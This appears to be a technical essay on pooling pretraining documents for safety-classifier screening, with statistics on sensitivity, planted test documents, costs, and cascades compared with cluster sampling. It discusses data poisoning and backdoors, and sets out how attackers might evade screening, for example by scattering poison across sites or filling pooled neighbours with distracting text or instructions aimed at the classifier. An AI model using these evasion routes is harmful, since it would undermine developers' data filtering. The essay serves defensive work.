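A developer pooling documents needs to know the largest pool in which their classifier still finds enough of the bad ones. Results for other classifiers are a poor guide, so the developer has to measure this by hiding known bad documents in pools of several sizes and counting how many the classifier finds. Pooled screening works only for documents that are recognisably bad on their own, so it does not protect against patterns spread over many harmless examples.

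### How many bad documents may survive

The choice of pool size starts with the number of bad documents the developer can tolerate missing. If at most *S* out of *N* may survive, the whole procedure needs a sensitivity of at least 1 − *S*/*N*. For a backdoor, *S* comes from poisoning experiments and *N* is the largest attack the developer wants to withstand. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents, so withstanding an attack with 1,000 documents requires a sensitivity of at least 90%.

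At 90% sensitivity, about half of attacks that use 1,000 documents would get more than 100 of them past the classifier. For a 95% chance that at most 100 get through, the sensitivity has to be about 91.5%. That figure assumes that the classifier misses documents independently, but an attacker will probably write all 1,000 in a similar way. If the classifier catches every example of nine kinds of poison and none of a tenth, its average sensitivity is 90%, but an attacker who uses the tenth kind gets every document through. The developer should therefore require the classifier to meet the target on each kind of poison tested, not just on average.

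For hazardous documents that nobody planted, *N* has to come from a random sample of the corpus. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They give a standard correction for a labeller's mistakes. If the labeller flags a share *q* of the sample, the estimated prevalence is

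(*q* − *f*) / (Se(1) − *f*),

where *f* is the false alarm rate on single items. Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 1.2% of the sample. The estimate is then 0.22%. If the false alarm rate is really 1.1%, the estimate halves. For rare hazards, it is safer to have experts check the flagged documents.

The correction can be large. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited 975 web documents that a safety classifier had put in its most severe category. The audit confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code.

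The target applies to Se(*k*) alone if the developer deletes flagged pools, and to both stages together if the developer retests the documents in them. With retesting, an overall target of 90% requires a pool sensitivity of 94.7% if Se(1) is 95% and the two results are independent. A simpler way to check the overall target is to send each planted document through the whole procedure and count those still flagged at the end. If Se(1) is below the target, no pool size will meet it, and the developer needs a better classifier.

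### Writing and placing the planted documents

The planted documents should resemble the text the classifier will read. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested classifiers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmful and harmless questions. A prompted Sonnet classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96. But when they added it as a second stage to a filter for real pretraining data, the filter became worse at reducing the trained model's harmful knowledge. They suspect the test answers were too unlike real documents.

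Rewriting real examples can add variety. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn biology papers into lecture transcripts, exams and news-style articles. They kept all versions of each paper together, in either the training data or the test data. A developer who adjusts the classifier's instructions on some planted documents should do the same, or the test will include versions of texts that the instructions were adjusted to fit. Twenty rewrites of one paper also give much less information than twenty different papers.

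The set should include subtle examples as well as obvious ones, and ideally some that another model has optimised to get past the classifier. Each example should go into its own pool of ordinary documents, since a rare poisoned document will nearly always be the only one in its pool. Its position should be random, because position affects some classifiers much more than others. Chen and colleagues, the LongGuard team, tested classifiers on inputs of about 8,000 and 16,000 words. One classifier's detection rate was 44 percentage points higher for unsafe texts at the beginning or end than for those in the middle, while position made little difference to the two that performed best on long inputs.

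The developer can test the same planted documents alone and at every pool size. The results then show which documents the classifier detects alone but misses in a pool, so the developer doesn't mistake an unlucky choice of documents for dilution. The developer must also keep a list of the planted documents so that none of them ends up in the training data.

Even a perfect result covers only the kinds of poison the developer thought of. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, similarly notes that a training set with "0%" unsafe images is free of them only according to the labeller used to build it.

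### How many documents a 95% target needs

Suppose the target for Se(*k*) is 95%, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of approving a pool size that falls short of it. If the classifier finds all of *n* planted documents, the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/*n*), which reaches 95% at *n* = 59. With more planted documents, the classifier can miss one of 93, two of 124 or five of 208, and the limit will still reach 95%.

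The test needs at least 59 documents, but a good classifier will often fail a test that small. The table gives the chance of passing with 59 documents and the number needed to raise that chance to about 80%.

| True sensitivity | Chance of finding all 59 | Documents for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | 124 |
| 98% | 30% | 234 |
| 97% | 17% | about 630 |

These numbers apply to each kind of poison separately. With 234 subtle and 234 obvious documents at four pool sizes, the test takes 1,872 verdicts, which cost about $19 at one cent each. Most of the work is writing 234 subtle documents that differ from one another.

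Trying several pool sizes and picking the largest that passes increases the risk of approving one that passed by luck. The developer can avoid this by starting with the smallest pool, moving up one size at a time and stopping at the first failure. The chance of approving any size that falls short then stays at 5%.

To estimate the pool false alarm rate *f*(*k*), the developer needs pools of ordinary documents, which are plentiful. Estimating an *f*(*k*) of 1% to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 pools. When bad documents are very rare, the developer can use the first 9,500 pools of the real screening, so the estimate requires no extra verdicts.

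A single test is not enough if the corpus or the classifier changes. Dobi and colleagues use their labeller only after it passes a test on expert-labelled examples. They then have people check a random sample of each day's items, and they regularly repeat the expert test. A developer who screens new web data every month could similarly mix a few fresh planted documents into each batch.

### The sensitivity limit comes first

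The developer now discards every pool size that misses the target and, from the rest, chooses the one that needs the fewest tests. When poison is very rare, the discarded sizes will usually include 1/√*p*, the best size for a perfect test.

The two limits on pool size can be far apart under Hwang's dilution formula. For very rare poison, the formula gives a pool of *k* examples a sensitivity of 1/*k*^*d*, so a 95% target allows pools of up to 0.95^(−1/*d*) examples. The largest pool is 3 if *d* is 0.0455, the value fitted to Covid-19 tests. The other limit, 1/√*p*, is 1,000 at a prevalence of 1 in a million. A pool of 1,000 would meet the target only if *d* were below 0.0074, about a sixth of the Covid-19 value.

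As prevalence falls, 1/√*p* grows but the sensitivity limit does not change. A limit of 16 documents, for example, determines the pool size at any prevalence below about 1 in 256. For a corpus with 250 poisoned documents among 155 million, the developer can therefore choose the pool size without knowing the prevalence, which is unknown when poison is hidden.

If each verdict took the same compute regardless of pool size, the loss from using smaller pools would be tolerable. Pools of 16 would need about 6% as many verdicts as testing each document separately, compared with 0.2% for pools of 1,000. But when a pool's documents are joined into one text, most of the compute goes to reading them, so pooling saves the developer much less at either size.

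### A worked example with safety classifiers

LongGuard's results for unsafe texts in long inputs can substitute for a calibration test. If 250 words count as one document, inputs of about 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 words are pools of 4, 16 and 64 documents. None of the 15 classifiers finds 95% of the unsafe texts even in a 250-word input, so all of them would miss the target above even without pooling. A weaker rule would allow the share found to fall by at most 5 percentage points from its level at 250 words.

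| Classifier | Loss in pools of 4 | Loss in pools of 16 | Loss in pools of 64 | Largest pool allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 16 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 2.6 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 16 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 3.3 | 7.9 | 25.0 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B (strict) | 4.8 | 15.9 | 57.0 | 4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 10.0 | 72.6 | 84.1 | no pooling |

The other ten classifiers also lose more than 5 points in pools of 4, so pooling is ruled out for 11 of the 15.

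Some of these decisions are close. The benchmark has 2,200 unsafe inputs at each length, and even if they were all independent, the upper 95% limit for the loss would be 4.3 points for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard in pools of 16, 5.0 for Qwen3Guard-Gen in pools of 4, and 6.4 for PolyGuard in pools of 16. A cautious developer would allow pools of 16 only for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard.

The cost estimates for these pools assume 1,000 tokens of instructions and 330 tokens per document, and ignore the short verdict. Testing a document alone costs as much as 1,330 input tokens. Testing it in a pool of 16 costs 1,000/16 + 330, or about 393, which is 70.5% less. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached instructions, the two costs fall to 430 and 336, and pooling saves only 21.8%.

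Retests after false alarms reduce the saving further. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard wrongly flagged 19.6% of the safe inputs at about 4,000 words, and Qwen3Guard-Gen 16.0% at about 1,000 words. All figures in the next table are percentages of the cost of testing each example separately.

| Classifier and pool size | Instructions | Saving on the first reading | Cost of retests | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
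| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, 16 | full price | 70.5% | 19.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, 16 | cached | 21.8% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4 | full price | 56.4% | 16.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4 | cached | 17.4% | 16.0% | 1.4% |

The saving almost disappears when the instructions are cached. With GPT-OSS-SafeGuard as the screener, deleting the flagged pools instead of retesting them would remove about a fifth of the corpus.

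The false alarm rates are probably too high for ordinary web text, because many of the benchmark's safe texts come from collections designed to look unsafe, such as harmless questions that cautious chatbots often refuse. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the net savings with cached instructions would be about 21% and 16%. But the filtered Wikipedia passages around the benchmark texts were unusually easy, and sixteen random web pages could include several borderline ones. Only a test on the developer's own corpus can show which effect is larger.

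The unsafe texts also vary widely in length, averaging 8 words in one source collection and 272 in another. Some fill a whole 250-word document, while others are a single sentence within it. The recall figures combine these cases, so the loss of recall is probably larger for short triggers.

Longer instructions make pooling more attractive. Pinterest's labeller uses about 3,000 tokens of policy and instructions and 400 tokens per image. Without caching, pooling the images could in theory save up to 88% of the input cost. If cached instructions were billed at a tenth of the normal price, it could save up to 43%. Pinterest caches its instructions and tests a sample of the images instead of pooling them.

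### Grouping by source or at random

The developer also has to decide which documents share a pool. Grouping related pages can put several bad documents in one pool, just as pooling samples by household can put several infected people's samples together in medical testing. If the classifier had an independent 80% chance of detecting each of three bad documents, it would flag the pool 99% of the time. The chances will not be fully independent, so the real gain is smaller. Hazardous documents that nobody planted are likely to cluster, because a site that hosts one dangerous protocol may well host others.

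A poisoner who scatters the documents over many sites removes this advantage, and grouping documents by similarity may not bring them back together. Similarity is usually measured with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026), in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, point out that similarity between embeddings mainly reflects topic and loses details that depend on a few tokens. A poisoned page about gardening and another about tax law would be put in different groups if they shared only a three-word trigger.

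Grouping pages by source can help an attacker who owns the whole website, because the attacker then also writes the poisoned page's neighbours in the pool. The attacker can make those neighbours long, dull and distracting, or fill them with instructions aimed at the classifier. If pages are pooled in a secret random order instead, the neighbours are other people's pages.

For deliberate poison, random pools are therefore safer, and Se(*k*) for a single bad document is the right figure to plan with. The developer can still remove near-duplicates before pooling, which blocks the easiest way to multiply a poisoned text. For natural hazards, grouping by source is worth trying, but the planted documents then have to go into matching groups, for example a dangerous protocol among ordinary virology pages. A classifier that easily finds the protocol among recipes might miss it among virology pages,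 or flag every virology pool.

Screening the corpus twice, once in groups and once at random, would cover both cases. With joined text, the second pass doubles the compute needed for reading, so pooling would take more compute than testing each document separately in all the cached examples above.

### Keyword lists and small classifiers

Developers who filter pretraining data today generally run a low-compute filter on every document rather than pooling documents. They may then use a better classifier on the few documents that look suspicious, an arrangement called a cascade.

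O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword filter as the first step in keeping knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers on dangerous biology. Any document with at least two of these terms went to ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier, and the rest went straight into the training data. The classifier received 8.4% of the 410 million pretraining documents.

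The keyword list caught 98% of the dangerous test documents. Between 44% and 58% of the documents it flagged were dangerous, depending on the test set, and the classifier then had to separate these from the harmless ones. It read long documents in pieces and flagged a document if any piece scored above the threshold, so that harmless text in other pieces would not dilute the score of a short dangerous passage.

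Filtering took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and about two thirds of that went into preparing training data for the classifier. But the filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the GPU time that training took. The filter evidently used the hardware much less efficiently than training did.

For this kind of hazard, filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target topics and made them resistant to learning those topics through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues also tried deleting every document that the keyword list flagged, without the second stage. Average scores on general knowledge tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. When text is plentiful, a developer can accept many false alarms from a first filter.

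For their chosen filter, Chen, Tucker and colleagues fine-tuned a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and ran it on every pretraining document, without a keyword stage. They used a small model because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. Its F1 on their artificial test was 0.94, slightly below Sonnet's 0.96. After filtering, a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss elsewhere. They do not report what share of harmful documents the filter missed.

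A small first filter saves computation because it uses fewer parameters per token. A classifier with 224 million parameters needs about 0.3% as much computation per token as a dense 70-billion-parameter model. Reading 550 billion tokens once with the larger model would take about two and a half times as much computation as O'Brien and colleagues used to train their model. Pooling documents does not reduce this, because the larger model still reads every token.

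Newer filters still use a small classifier but apply it to units smaller than a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from training text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their 224-million-parameter classifier had an F1 of 0.894 on tokens, and a version for whole documents reached 0.941. For their largest model, removing tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing whole documents. Pooling makes filtering decisions coarser, especially when a developer deletes whole pools.

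Small classifiers also suit common kinds of harm. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label three million web pages, then trained a 149-million-parameter model on some of the labeled pages. They found that 2.1% to 4.1% of the pages in large web collections were toxic. At that prevalence, even a perfect pooled test that took the same compute at any pool size would work best in pools of only 5 to 7. The small model had a precision of 88% and a recall of 81%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, which found only 79% of the toxic pages that human experts had marked, so the true recall may be lower.

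Some filters in current use are less specific. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus, with filters for individual harms still to come. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists high costs and errors among the difficulties.

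### When a cascade beats pooling

A cascade and a pooled test can be compared by the share of bad documents they keep for further checking and how much work they leave for the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list passed on 98% of the dangerous documents and cut the later work by about 92%. In the worked example, pools of 16 kept 97% of the unsafe texts that GPT-OSS-SafeGuard could find in short inputs, and saved 51% of the cost without caching or 2% with it. The experiments used different kinds of text, so the similar losses may be a coincidence, but the difference in savings is too large for the difference in text to explain.

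Adding pooling to a keyword filter saves little extra work. If the keyword list has already removed 92% of the work, pools of 16 can save at most half of the remaining 8%. Pooling also creates another chance to miss each bad document.

The keyword list works so well because dangerous biology has its own vocabulary, whereas a poisoned recipe has no distinctive words to search for. If a first filter can't detect the poison and passes on a random 8% of the corpus, it passes on only 8% of the poisoned documents. The developer should therefore test the first filter with the same planted documents as the pools, because a filter that finds 98% of the dangerous protocols might find hardly any of the subtle backdoors. To find those backdoors, the developer must choose between pooling and reading every document singly, and could reserve pooling for the documents that the first filter did not pass on.

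Screening every example individually may be feasible for a small corpus. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports using a classifier based on Qwen3-32B to label an entire fine-tuning set.

### Consulting a language model on uncertain cases

A low-compute classifier's score can be used both to flag suspicious documents and to indicate the classifier's confidence. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini uses two thresholds. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, rejects it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between.

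The probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had 2.04%. A cascade that passed about 8% of inputs from the probe to Flash had a lower error than either. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. However, the uncertainty is large, and most of the confidence intervals overlap.

Two features of this system do not carry over to training data. First, the probe adds almost no computation because Gemini already processes the user's prompt. A developer with a raw corpus has to run some model over every document to compute the features, so a small model is preferable. Second, the error measure weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Somebody searching for poison would instead lower both thresholds and send more documents to the language model.

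Database researchers have developed similar cascades for questions such as which court opinions reverse a lower court. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four of these systems, each of which sets the two thresholds using a small sample labeled by the more compute-intensive model. The paper separately measures two possible causes of a poor result. The first filter's scores may not distinguish the documents well enough, or the system may set bad thresholds even though the scores are good enough.

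Their target is accuracy, meaning agreement with the expensive model, and *Towards Online Adaptive LLM-based Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses the same target. When poison is rare, a cascade could meet this target by labeling every document clean without ever running the expensive model. The developer therefore needs a target for sensitivity, which Hou and colleagues note that some of the systems support. But a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain 0.01 bad ones on average, far too few to set a threshold.

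Planted documents solve this problem too. The developer scores them with the cheap classifier, sets the lower threshold so that at least 95% of them score above it, and counts how many ordinary documents also do, which gives the number of expensive verdicts needed. If 5% of ordinary documents score above the threshold, the cascade avoids 95% of the expensive verdicts. If 80% do, it avoids only 20%, and pooling might be cheaper for this poison. With cached instructions, the pools of 16 in the worked example cost at least 78% as much as single testing, so a cascade would cost less than pooling as long as it escalated less than about three quarters of the corpus.

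### Testing a few members of each cluster

Another way to reduce the number of compute-intensive verdicts is to test a sample from each group of similar documents and apply the result to the whole group. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) used this method to select high-quality web text. It arranged the documents in a tree of clusters by the similarity of their embeddings. The program started at the top of the tree and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate up to 100 randomly chosen pieces of text from each cluster it reached. If the average rating was high, the program kept the whole cluster, and if it was low, discarded it. Otherwise it moved down to the smaller clusters inside.

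Flash had to read less than 10% of the text pieces. Models trained on the selected text scored 1% to 5% better, in relative terms, than models trained on a random selection. The expensive model can judge a cluster without reading most of its members, which it cannot do with a pool of joined documents, so the need to read every document does not limit the saving.

For rare poison, this is also the method's weakness. In a cluster of 10,000 pages with one poisoned page, a sample of 100 includes that page only 1% of the time. Even when it does, 99 good ratings outweigh the bad one and the program keeps the cluster. The mathematical guarantee has the same limit. With high probability, the average quality of the kept text is at least

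1 − *β* − √(log(1.3*K*/*δ*)/*n*),

where 1 − *β* is the threshold for keeping a cluster, *K* the number of clusters in the final division, *δ* the accepted chance of failure and *n* the number of ratings per cluster. With 100 ratings, 1,000 clusters and a 5% chance of failure, the last term is 0.32. The guarantee therefore allows the average to be 32 percentage points below the threshold, and it gives no assurance about any single page.

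Cluster sampling beats pooling when bad documents are common and similar to one another, as spam and low-quality pages often are. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern for database questions. Sampling from clusters was fastest when the answer depended on a document's topic, but a small language model worked better as the first filter when the question required reasoning about the text. Their method starts with clusters and, if these are too mixed, trains a classifier on the labels already collected. On three collections of 10,000 documents, it was 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as the best earlier method and met its 90% accuracy target for 95% of the questions.

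A developer could use cluster sampling to find hazardous parts of the web, such as a forum devoted to making explosives, and remove them before any finer search. Finding the isolated hazardous documents that remain would still require a classifier that reads every document, alone or in a pool.
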